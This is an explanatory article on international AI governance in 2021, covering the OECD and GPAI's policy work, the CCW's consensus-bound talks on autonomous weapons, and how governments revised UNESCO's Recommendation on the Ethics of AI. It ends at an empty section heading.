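# International AI governance in 2021: the UNESCO Recommendation and the autonomous weapons talks

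## The international bodies dealing with AI at the start of 2021

International AI governance is the work that governments do together to agree on rules or standards for artificial intelligence. At the start of 2021 no treaty dealt specifically with AI. European institutions were preparing rules for their own region, and governments from further afield met on the subject in several places. Four of these differed sharply in membership and powers:

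- UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture
- the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons
- the OECD, an economic policy organisation of mostly wealthy democracies
- the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments, then half a year old, that organises expert projects

Two of these bodies faced deadlines in 2021. UNESCO's members expected a draft text on AI ethics in November. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) were due to decide in December what to do about autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action.

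### Treaties, protocols and soft law

A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds only the states that consent to it. States usually consent by ratifying the treaty after their own parliament or government has approved it. A protocol is a treaty that adds to an earlier treaty.

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980) sets out scope and procedure but does not itself ban any weapon. The restrictions are in five protocols, which cover landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, explosives left behind after a war, and weapons that injure with undetectable fragments. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and can decline the rest. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and only for the states that have.

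Soft law is an agreed international text that governments say they will follow but have no legal duty to. It needs no ratification, so it can apply as soon as governments adopt it, and national lawmakers can borrow its wording. However, a government can disregard it without breaking the law.

International humanitarian law, the binding law of armed conflict, already covered AI in war. It requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and to aim attacks only at military targets. It also prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Its core is the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2004) also counts the CCW among the law's principal instruments.

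| Body | Members in January 2021 | Notable absences | How it decides | Legal force of its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 37 states | China, Russia | Agreement of all members | Recommendations do not bind; formal Decisions do |
| GPAI | 18 states and the EU | China, Russia, Israel | Council of ministers; two-thirds vote to admit members | None |
| UNESCO | 193 states | United States, Israel | Simple majority for recommendations, two-thirds for conventions | Recommendations do not bind; conventions bind states that ratify |
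| CCW | 125 states | None of the largest military powers | Consensus | Protocols bind states that accept them |

### The OECD and GPAI

The OECD's highest body is its Council, which is made up of ambassadors from the member countries, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). The Council acts by mutual agreement, so one member can block a proposal, although a member with doubts can abstain and let the others proceed. It can issue binding Decisions or non-binding Recommendations.

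For AI the Council chose a Recommendation. In May 2019 it adopted the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The text has two halves. The first sets out five principles for organisations and people who build or run AI systems:

- AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
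- It should respect human rights, democratic values and fairness.
- People should be able to understand when they are dealing with AI and to challenge its results.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their working life.
- Those who develop, deploy or operate a system should answer for its proper functioning.

The second half recommends that governments invest in AI research, support the data and infrastructure that AI needs, shape policy so that trustworthy systems can move from research into use, prepare workers for change, and cooperate across borders. These recommendations are so general that a government could adopt the Principles without changing any laws, which helps to explain how quickly they spread. Six non-members, including Brazil and Argentina, signed up at the same time as the OECD's members. A month later the G20 endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD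 text, with the support of China and Russia, which are not OECD members.

In February 2020 the OECD opened its AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI), which tracks national AI policies and publishes analysis of them but does not make rules.

*Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, the launch announcement reposted by FCC Singapore, traces GPAI to a joint statement by Canada and France in June 2018 and their plan for an "International Panel on Artificial Intelligence". The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, took up the proposal, by then called GPAI, at its 2019 summit in Biarritz and agreed in May 2020 to launch it.

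Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence on 15 June 2020. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) tied the new body to the values in the OECD's Recommendation. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain joined on 4 December, as Gov.pl's *Poland joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* reported, bringing the total to nineteen members.

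GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes a Council of ministers or their deputies that makes the final decisions. A Steering Committee of five government and six non-government representatives draws up work plans. Between 100 and 150 experts carry out projects in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The experts take part as individuals and do not represent their countries. The OECD hosts the secretariat in Paris, and centres in Montréal and Paris support the experts.

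GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), a revision of the founding rules, state that membership creates no legal obligations and that GPAI does no work on national defence. A country that wants to join has to endorse the OECD's AI values and then win two-thirds of the Council's votes. Members who have already accepted the same values have less to disagree about, which makes decisions easier to reach. The OECD also chooses its members, which makes its unanimity requirement easier to meet.

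### UNESCO

UNESCO, by contrast, is open to any member of the United Nations as of right, and almost all were members in 2021, including China and Russia.

The United States and Israel were not members of UNESCO at the start of 2021. Both had stopped paying their dues in 2011, when UNESCO admitted Palestine. Under the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), a member loses its vote once it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous year, and the two countries lost theirs in 2013. They gave notice of withdrawal in 2017. Under the constitution, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following year, so both left on 31 December 2018. The United States, which had the largest AI companies, would therefore have no vote on UNESCO's text about AI.

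UNESCO's decisions belong to the General Conference, which meets every two years and gives each member one vote. Under the constitution, the conference can adopt a recommendation by a simple majority of the members present and voting, but an international convention, or treaty, needs two-thirds. A convention binds only the states that ratify it, while a recommendation needs no ratification and is addressed to every member, including any that voted against it.

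Members take on two duties when the General Conference adopts a recommendation. Within a year of the session's close, they must submit the text to their competent national authorities, meaning whichever parliament or ministry could act on it. They must also report to UNESCO on what they have done about it, at times the Conference sets. These duties are legally binding, although the recommendation is not, because they come from UNESCO's constitution, which is a treaty. A government that chooses not to apply the text must therefore still report on it. The constitution sets no penalty for a late or empty report, however, so the strength of the reporting duty depends on how closely other members watch for compliance.

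UNESCO's members chose a recommendation, the weaker form of instrument, before they had a text. In November 2019 the General Conference instructed the Director-General to prepare "an international standard-setting instrument" on AI ethics in that form, for a decision at the 2021 session. *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes that instruction in its preamble and asks states to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis". The drafters therefore knew from the start that they were writing soft law and that a simple majority could adopt it.

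### The CCW and its consensus rule

The CCW is open to every state, and by 2021 it had 125 parties. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel were all parties, and all five are listed as speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). None of the other three bodies included all five. States outside the treaty can attend as observers.

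Any party can propose a protocol on a new category of weapon. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, want a conference on the proposal, the UN Secretary-General must convene one. The parties can also take up such a proposal at a Review Conference, the meeting held about every five years that sets the convention's future work. A majority is enough to get a proposal considered, but the parties adopt protocols by consensus, so a single state can block one by objecting.

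In practice the chair reads out a proposal and asks for objections, and a single objection defeats it, however many states support it. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) notes that the rule "allows a single country to block a proposal". A state that wants new law therefore has to persuade every other state, including those that like the existing law, not to object.

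The rule also shapes decisions that do pass. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter on the year 2019 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe an argument over how long the talks should last. Almost every state wanted 30 days of meetings over 2020 and 2021. Only Russia insisted on 20, citing the convention's poor finances. The parties settled on 10 days in 2020 and 10 to 20 in 2021, leaving the exact number to their 2020 meeting. One state's objection had thus kept the others from securing the full 30 days. Most states also favoured the term "human control", but at the US delegation's insistence it was dropped as a stand-alone phrase from the 2019 final report.

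A protocol would not bind a state that refused to accept it. States that dislike a protocol probably block it anyway because a ban among other countries, adopted inside the UN treaty, would still put political pressure on those that stayed out.

The veto has a weak legal basis. In IFSH's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from a Hamburg peace research institute, Elvira Rosert calls consensus more a tradition than a written requirement. The convention requires states to adopt new protocols "in the same manner" as the convention itself. Governments adopted the convention without a vote in 1980, but only because they could not agree on how to vote. In 1995 the UN's legal office advised that this failure to agree had set no rule for the future and that the parties could choose another procedure. Rosert proposes a two-thirds majority, with consensus kept as the goal.

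The written rules support her first point. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refers back to the convention and does not mention consensus. Her route to reform is less convincing. She points out that a majority of the parties makes a quorum for changing the procedure, but a quorum is only the number of states that must be present. The conference would still have to decide to start voting, and a state that benefits from the veto could object to that decision too.

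Supporters of a ban could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Willing governments did this in 1997 for anti-personnel landmines and in 2008 for cluster munitions, after CCW members could not agree to ban them. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, and Rosert herself grants that states are more likely to comply with rules that everyone has accepted.

The CCW began holding informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014. Its 2016 Review Conference created a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group), open to all parties. The group can only make recommendations to the parties, which make the decisions. Its mandate, the agreed statement of its task and intended result, was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations".

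The group's main product by 2021 was a list of 11 guiding principles, which the CCW's parties adopted in November 2019. In shortened form they are:

- (a) International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones.
- (b) Humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
- (c) The interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. How much interaction that takes depends on the weapon and the setting.
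- (d) States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
- (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon they study, develop or acquire.
- (f) They should consider security against hacking, and the risk that terrorists obtain the weapons or that the weapons spread.
- (g) Risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment.
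- (h) States should consider how the technology might help them comply with the law.
- (i) Policy should not treat the machines as if they were human.
- (j) Nothing agreed in the CCW should hamper peaceful uses of the technology.
- (k) The CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the issue, since it seeks to balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns.

Much of this restates law that states had already accepted. Principle (c), the only one added in 2019, comes closest to the main dispute but leaves open how much human involvement is enough. The group affirmed the whole list "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so no state had conceded anything. According to the Arms Control Association, the meeting that endorsed the principles could not agree to begin a formal process towards a legal instrument.

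The parties widened the mandate for 2020 and 2021, asking the group to clarify, consider and develop a "normative and operational framework". Russia had resisted the word "development" before giving way. The pandemic then delayed the work for most of a year. Bruun reports in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the institute's chapter on 2020, that Russia stayed away from a partly online session in September and that the November session did not take place. The states that attended in September were still divided. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of some 120 mostly developing countries, wanted the group to work towards a legally binding instrument. Australia, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States thought that would be counterproductive.

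## The OECD AI Policy Observatory and the Global Partnership on AI in 2021

While the weapons talks stood still, the OECD and GPAI got on with work that did not depend on governments agreeing to new rules.

### The observatory's database and experts

At the observatory's launch, the OECD announced a partnership with the European Commission, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI policy observatory and announces co-operation with EU*. The two organisations run a joint database of national AI policies. By mid-2021 it held over 600 initiatives from more than 60 countries, according to OECD slides. The initiatives range from national strategies to scholarship schemes.

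Governments supply the database's entries on their own AI policies, appointing national contact points to fill in an online survey. The OECD's *Guidance to National Contact Points contributing to the OECD database*, updated in 2023, lists the questions. Contact points have to explain who coordinates AI policy across their government, what the country is doing about each of the five OECD recommendations, and how it handles ethical problems such as unfairness. For each initiative, they also choose from 25 types of policy instrument, give a budget and state whether anyone has evaluated it. If they cannot answer a question, they leave it blank and tell the OECD's staff. They can correct their country's old entries, but the guidance mentions no independent check of what governments choose to report.

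The observatory also has a network of experts from governments, companies, universities and trade unions. One of its working groups was developing a way to classify AI systems by the setting they operate in, the data they use, the type of model and the task they perform. Regulators in different countries could then describe the same system in the same terms. Another group began studying national AI policies in June 2020.

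### The June 2021 study of national policies

The policy group's work led to *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021), the first report on how governments were carrying out the OECD's recommendations. It drew on the database and on 24 case studies, which the experts discussed at ten online meetings. Many of the speakers were officials describing their own government's policies. They included speakers from China's science ministry and Egypt's communications ministry, although neither country belongs to the OECD.

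National AI strategies were still new. Canada, Finland, Japan and the United Kingdom had been among the first to write them, around 2017, and Brazil launched its own in 2021. Governments had chosen several ways to oversee this work, and some combined them:

- **An existing ministry:** Estonia's economics ministry wrote the national strategy. At least ten countries shared the job between ministries, as Germany did among three.
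- **A new coordinating office:** The United States opened its National AI Initiative Office in January 2021. Singapore also created a national AI office.
- **An expert advisory council:** Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom each had one.
- **A data ethics body:** Germany's Data Ethics Commission published recommendations on algorithmic systems in 2019, and a British centre reviewed bias in algorithmic decisions in 2020.

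Government AI budgets varied widely. The United States was spending at least $1 billion a year on non-defence AI research, while Canada's federal and provincial governments had set aside C$300 million for 2017 to 2022. Plans for AI's wider effects on the labour market were at a very early stage.

Galindo-Romero and colleagues found no binding rules written for AI systems in general as of January 2021, although some countries had rules for particular uses, such as driverless cars. Most governments relied on ethical guidelines that largely matched the OECD AI Principles. The similarity is weak evidence that the Principles influenced the guidelines, because some of the guidelines came first. The European Commission's expert group, for example, introduced its guidelines in December 2018, five months before the OECD adopted the Principles.

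The study could not show whether the policies worked. Only Canada, Germany, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission had published progress reports, and these mostly listed milestones. Canada's report, among the more detailed, credited the national strategy with recruiting or retaining 109 leading researchers. It also reported that university-level enrolment in mathematics and computing had grown by 26% since 2015–16, compared with 3% for all subjects. Canada announced the strategy only in 2017, so part of that growth may have come before it.

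Susan Ariel Aaronson, a researcher at George Washington University, later checked the database itself. In *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI* (2022), she counted 814 entries from 61 countries and the EU, of which 30 were blank and four were duplicates. Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of the initiatives, but she found only four completed evaluations with a clear method. Most of the others described what a programme had done without testing whether it had met its aims. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Building Trust in AI* (2023), which summarises her findings, adds that some links did not work and that she could find no evidence of government action for some entries.

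Aaronson also found that only 41 initiatives, about 5%, aimed to make AI trustworthy. That figure is probably too low. According to *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, a section of her published paper, she searched the initiatives' titles for words such as "trust" and "ethical", which left out relevant measures with plainer names. The OECD counted 170, but it relied on governments' descriptions of their own initiatives.

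### GPAI's Paris summit and projects

GPAI held its second annual summit in Paris on 11–12 November 2021. Eighteen member countries and the European Union sent representatives, and Canada handed the chair of GPAI's Council to France, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021). *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)*, an OECD.AI page from after the summit, lists 25 members. The six that had joined since the start of the year were Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Israel and Sweden.

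The working groups were due to present ten topics, according to Digital Watch's *2nd GPAI Summit*. The groups had modest resources. GPAI's members paid for its secretariat mainly through voluntary contributions, and GPAI expected experts to work six to eight hours a month without pay.

The Responsible AI group had set up five committees, on drug discovery, climate and biodiversity, education, social media, and ways of governing AI, such as audits and certification. According to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021), the group then chose two projects of its own for the year, on climate and on social media. It pursued drug discovery jointly with a subgroup on pandemics and postponed work on education and auditing.

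For the climate project, the group worked on advice to governments with two specialist organisations, Climate Change AI and the Centre for AI & Climate. The resulting report makes 48 recommendations and was first presented at the COP26 climate conference on 8 November, according to Climate Change AI's *Climate Change and AI* (2021). It recommends that governments open up useful data, fund research that combines AI and climate science, and help regulated industries such as energy adopt proven tools. It also covers the damage AI can do through the energy that computing uses and through applications that raise emissions. Biodiversity, which is also in the committee's title, was left for 2022.

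#### The social media project

The social media project examined whether recommender algorithms, which choose what appears in each user's feed, lead people towards harmful content. These algorithms record what a user clicks on and then show more of the same. But the user can only click on items the algorithm has already selected, so its early choices affect what it learns later. This feedback could gradually narrow a person's feed and, because people also tend to share hostile or false messages, push it towards extremes.

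The experts first reviewed the existing studies, some of which found significant harm, some small effects and others none. They attributed the disagreement to the studies' methods, since nearly all the researchers had worked from outside the platforms and could not properly test whether the algorithm caused the behaviour they saw. Companies can test this by showing different versions of an algorithm to different groups of users and comparing what the groups do. They already run such experiments to increase the time and attention users give to a platform.

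The experts therefore recommended that governments ask companies to run the same kind of experiment and measure users' attitudes to terrorist and violent extremist content. They chose that category because companies and governments were already cooperating on it. A company would reveal the effects of its algorithm but not its design or any personal data. New Zealand's government invited one company to take part.

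The plan's weakness was that it needed a company's consent. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, described a year of talks with companies, which had mostly sent lawyers and policy staff although the questions were about engineering. The talks led the United States, New Zealand, Twitter and Microsoft to announce a pilot. But news of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter came as the report was going to press, and the experts still had no results, though their research design was sound.

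#### Data and work

The Data Governance group studied data trusts, institutions that manage data on behalf of the people who provide it. Its partners surveyed 45 organisations and researchers and reviewed the law in 11 jurisdictions. According to GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2021), a trust needs a legal duty to act in the interests of the people it serves, and this duty is most firmly established in common-law systems such as England's. The model may therefore be hard to copy in other legal systems. Most data trust pilots were in Europe and North America.

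The same group's data justice project studied who gains and loses from the way AI developers collect and use data. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, reviewed the literature and began drafting guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities. It planned to test them with 12 partner organisations, through 12 workshops and 120 interviews, by March 2022.

GPAI's Future of Work group collected examples of AI in workplaces. Five students interviewed companies in Canada, France, Italy and Spain, which raised the total from 54 cases to 84. Its *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2021) concludes that most of the trials succeeded but went no further, often because the system did not fit the way people worked. At a nuclear power plant, a tool for analysing incidents gave the technician too much to take in. At a dairy producer, a system for detecting bacteria made it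 too complicated to decide who would be responsible for contamination. The sample was not representative. More than half of the original 54 cases came from Western Europe, and none came from Africa or South America.

#### AI safety researchers in GPAI

The Responsible AI group included people known for work on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who has since become a prominent voice on AI risk, co-chaired it. Jack Clark was a member. The group's report lists his employer as OpenAI in one place and as Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021, in another. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had warned that people could lose control of highly capable AI, was an observer.

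The three groups' reports deal with the uses and harms of AI that already existed, and none discusses risks from more capable systems. The social media project came closest, because it studied systems that can change people's behaviour while pursuing a measurable goal.

### The case for and against these bodies

The best argument for the OECD and GPAI's work is that it gave governments common evidence and terms. Despite her criticisms, Aaronson calls OECD.AI the world's best source of information on public AI policies. The European Commission reports that its joint monitoring with the OECD now serves as a baseline for updating EU members' national AI plans. GPAI's experts agreed on a definition of data trusts, which made it easier to compare projects in different countries.

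Taking part also had few political drawbacks for governments. China could present its policies to the OECD's experts without joining the organisation or accepting new duties. GPAI grew from 15 members to 25 in under two years, probably in part because membership required so little of them.

The experts' freedom also made their recommendations easy to ignore. Canada's minister could only encourage GPAI's members to use them, and each working group's report carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the members' views. GPAI's report on the Future of Work group's work criticizes all existing AI ethics guidelines for being non-binding and leaving workers exposed to abuse. Yet the group planned to write another set of principles, which GPAI had no power to enforce.

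Limited membership and overlapping work were further problems. China and Russia were outside both bodies, which therefore could not settle differences between the main military and technological rivals. Galindo-Romero and colleagues list eleven international forums working on AI, and several organisations were building a shared website to track their projects. The OECD was also surveying companies about AI at work while GPAI collected its workplace cases, although the two consulted each other to avoid duplication.

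Low uptake is the more serious criticism, because a body without binding powers achieves little unless governments use its work. The Commission's use of the OECD data is an example of influence. There is less evidence of influence from GPAI's 2021 projects. A year later, the social media team had secured only the announcement of a pilot.

### GPAI's integration with the OECD

At GPAI's annual summit in Tokyo in November 2022, its ministers reaffirmed their commitment to the OECD AI Principles, according to ActuIA (2022). In 2024 GPAI formed an "integrated partnership" with the OECD. OECD.AI now publishes GPAI's work and draws on experts from over 44 countries, according to the *GPAI and OECD.AI Brochure* (2024). The partnership was a natural step because the two already shared a secretariat host and a set of principles, and it removed some of the overlap between them.

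The observatory's database also grew, and by March 2025 it held more than 1,000 initiatives from 69 countries and territories and the EU, according to *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), a page that the OECD kept updating. The OECD then replaced the database with a redesigned tool, presented in *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, that covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. OECD analysts now submit entries alongside the national contact points, according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), so the database no longer depends only on what governments report.

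The navigator was in use in April 2026. The OECD has also developed a toolkit in which officials answer questions about their country's AI policies and priorities, and AI then finds relevant examples from elsewhere. *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* still uses GPAI's name, listing delegates involved in "OECD/GPAI processes" among the toolkit's intended users.

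## UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

In 2021 the OECD and GPAI worked from principles their members had already accepted, while UNESCO had to write its own in wording that its much wider membership could accept. The work took twenty months. Several drafts survive, and comparing them shows how governments changed the experts' text.

### How experts and governments wrote the text

UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, appointed a group of experts in March 2020. They worked online because of the pandemic and finished UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) by mid-May. A consultation followed from June to August. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that it drew more than 800 online responses, over 500 participants at regional meetings and about 500 at workshops, and produced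 more than 50,000 comments in all. The experts completed this revised version on 7 September and sent it to governments.

Governments commented on the draft in writing and negotiated in the spring of 2021. They settled the wording on 25 June, the date on UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on Tuesday 23 November. UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the day as Thursday, but Thursday was the day Azoulay presented the text to the press, according to Saudi Gazette's *UNESCO member states adopt first global agreement on AI ethics* (2021).

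Two of the most quoted clauses changed as follows:

| Version | Social scoring and mass surveillance | Life-and-death decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, May 2020 | No clause | Only a general statement that humans keep ultimate responsibility |
| Experts, September 2020 | No clause | A human should have the final say |
| Governments, June 2021 | AI "should not be used" for either | A human should have the final say, including when effects are hard to reverse; "as a rule", AI should not make such decisions |
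| Adopted text, November 2021 | Same as June | Same as June |

Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or supposed trustworthiness. Governments added the clause against it, which is surprising because diplomats more often weaken an expert text than add prohibitions to it. Governments also strengthened the wording on life-and-death decisions, although the phrase "as a rule" allows exceptions that the text does not list.

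However, governments narrowed the text's coverage of weapons. The experts' September draft had listed "weaponization" among its ethical issues. Governments replaced it with the vaguer "dual use" and limited the whole Recommendation to matters within UNESCO's mandate. A state developing autonomous weapons could therefore argue that the clause on life-and-death decisions does not apply to these weapons.

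Other changes made the text easier for governments to accept. Governments inserted the words "on a voluntary basis" and deleted both a call for an international legal framework on AI and a plan for UNESCO to publish an index comparing countries' AI ethics policies. The experts had listed sexual orientation and gender identity among the characteristics that make no difference to human dignity, but the adopted text omits both and ends the list with "any other grounds".

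Governments weakened parts of the text, but they also added a provision on testing risky systems before release and a stronger one on environmental harm. On the whole, they were willing to set stricter standards for AI but reluctant to let others measure their compliance.

### Values, principles and policy areas

The text that UNESCO adopted has 141 numbered paragraphs and avoids a fixed definition of AI, because any definition would date. It covers systems that process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", from research through to disposal. Its four values are human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles turn these values into more practical guidance:

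- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- public awareness and literacy
- governance that involves many groups and adapts as technology changes

Most of these overlap with the OECD AI Principles. The Recommendation differs more in its eleven policy areas, which take up more than half of the document: impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health. Some of the advice is unusually detailed for a global text. For instance, the Recommendation says governments should set aside public money for schemes that help women and girls, and study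 how translation software and voice assistants affect endangered languages.

The Recommendation also has a short part on monitoring. Governments should evaluate their own AI ethics policies, and UNESCO can help by supplying methods and collecting examples of good practice. Paragraph 134 lists further options that states "may wish to consider", such as a national ethics commission.

### The most specific provisions

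**Paragraph 26** sets conditions for using AI. The experts had wanted users to justify their choice of AI method, and governments extended this to the decision to use AI at all. The method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, must not violate human rights, and should suit the context and have "rigorous scientific foundations". If governments applied the last condition, it could rule out many uses of AI, such as inferring honesty from facial expressions, which has little scientific support. The paragraph also contains the clauses on irreversible decisions, social scoring and mass surveillance.

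Paragraph 36 allows people to cede control to AI "in limited contexts" for efficacy, but they remain responsible. It ends by stating that, as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems. The text doesn't specify how much human involvement this requires, so a doctor who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds has still formally made the decision.

**Paragraphs 50–53** describe ethical impact assessment, a study of how an AI system could affect people and the environment. Governments should create a framework for these studies, which cover human rights, labour rights and effects on vulnerable groups. Developers should test a system that may endanger human rights before putting it on the market, in real-world conditions if necessary. Governments and businesses should then monitor it throughout its life. Paragraph 53 goes furthest by calling for regulation that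 sets out an assessment procedure, especially for public authorities, and includes outside review. The experts had wanted public authorities to open their assessments to the public. Governments added "where appropriate", which lets an authority decide whether to do so.

Paragraph 68 says governments should make sure that a person or organisation is always answerable for what an AI system does. It also says they should not give AI systems legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament had suggested considering a status of "electronic person" for advanced robots. One danger of granting legal personality is that a company could shift its liability onto a system with no money to pay compensation.

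**Paragraph 86** deals with the environmental impact of AI. Governments should make sure that developers favour methods that use less data and energy, and should require evidence that an application will work or that its safeguards justify using it. Without such evidence, "the precautionary principle must be favoured", which means protecting against possible harm before anyone has proved it. AI should not be used where it does disproportionate damage to the environment. Governments added the last two provisions to the experts' draft, but did not say who decides what is disproportionate.

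### Safety and the risks of advanced AI

Two paragraphs of the Recommendation deal directly with safety. Under paragraph 27, those responsible for AI should prevent and eliminate both accidental harms and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The only method included is better access to good data for training and validating models, in ways that protect privacy. Good data helps, but a model trained on it can still behave dangerously.

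Paragraph 64 of the Recommendation calls on states and international organisations to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors can check systems objectively. It also calls on governments and companies to keep funding research into safety risks. These measures are close to what AI safety researchers have asked for, but the paragraph sets no deadline and makes no organisation responsible for the work.

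The Recommendation does not discuss whether people could lose control of a highly capable system, whether a system could deceive its testers, or whether AI could speed up its own development. It includes a general clause on preventing "potentially malicious uses" but does not mention biological weapons or other mass-casualty attacks. The main long-term concern it raises is about human self-understanding, since AI might challenge people's "special sense of experience and agency".

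The experts' May 2020 version went further, calling for continuous research into the safety risks of "long-term AI" in order "to avoid catastrophic harms". By September, before governments began negotiating, the experts had replaced this with a general reference to safety research. It was probably an easy cut, since few governments treated catastrophic risk from AI as a practical concern in 2020 and the subject lay outside UNESCO's usual fields.

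### The claim that the text bans social scoring

UN News reported that the Recommendation "explicitly bans" using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* also described a ban. It quoted Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official who spoke for the guidelines, on why such technologies are "invasive".

The wording does not support the claim that the Recommendation bans AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. AI systems "should not" be used for these purposes, and states apply the whole text voluntarily. The same paragraph uses firmer wording for human rights, which the use of AI "must not" violate. The text defines neither "social scoring" nor "mass surveillance", so a government can endorse the clause and deny that its own programmes fall under it.

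Several governments had reason to want that freedom. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) points out that some of the states that adopted the text are known to use AI to watch minorities and dissidents. China had 16 of the world's 20 most surveilled cities, according to research cited by the South China Morning Post. Some mass surveillance does break binding law, such as the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But China has signed the covenant and never ratified it, and the Recommendation adds nothing to the covenant's legal force.

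When journalists pointed out that the Recommendation was not binding, UNESCO officials reasonably replied that it was a step in the right direction and that governments knew the world needed it, IPS reported. Azoulay recalled that many people had thought agreement among 193 states nearly impossible. Monitaur's *China backs UN pledge to ban (its own) social scoring* (2021), a summary of a Politico article, adds that China had never before signed an international organisation's principles against mass surveillance with AI. Campaigners can now cite a standard that China has accepted.

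Soft law can also become binding. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not a treaty, but governments turned much of it into two treaties in 1966, after eighteen years of further negotiation. The precedent gives little reason to expect quick results.

The EU's ban on some social scoring is poor evidence of UNESCO's influence. The European Commission proposed the ban in April 2021, two months before governments settled the UNESCO text, and the ban became law in 2024. VentureBeat's *UN recommendations point to need for AI ethics guidelines* also describes the Recommendation as following the EU's proposal. If either text influenced the other, the EU's proposal probably influenced the Recommendation.

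The Recommendation seems most likely to matter in countries that have not yet written AI laws and want a model with wide support. It is much less likely to change the behaviour of a government that already depends on mass surveillance.

### The Council of Europe's binding treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was working towards a binding treaty on AI. In December 2021, days after UNESCO's vote, its AI committee proposed elements of that treaty, including bans or moratoriums on the most dangerous uses. The committee singled out social scoring that decides access to essential services, and biometric systems that could lead to mass surveillance.

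Governments negotiated until 2024, with the United States, Canada and Japan among the non-European participants. The Council of Europe adopted the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* in May 2024 and opened it for signature in September. States that join must assess the risks of AI systems to human rights and give people ways to challenge harmful decisions. However, the treaty excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security. It also lets them choose how to deal with private companies, and requires them only to consider whether they need any bans.

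The treaty takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By mid-2025 the signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Canada and Japan, but none of them had ratified it. China had not signed. The treaty's advantage over UNESCO's Recommendation is that it binds the states that ratify it, but it reached fewer countries, took longer and ended up with a weaker provision on social scoring.

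### Implementation since 2021

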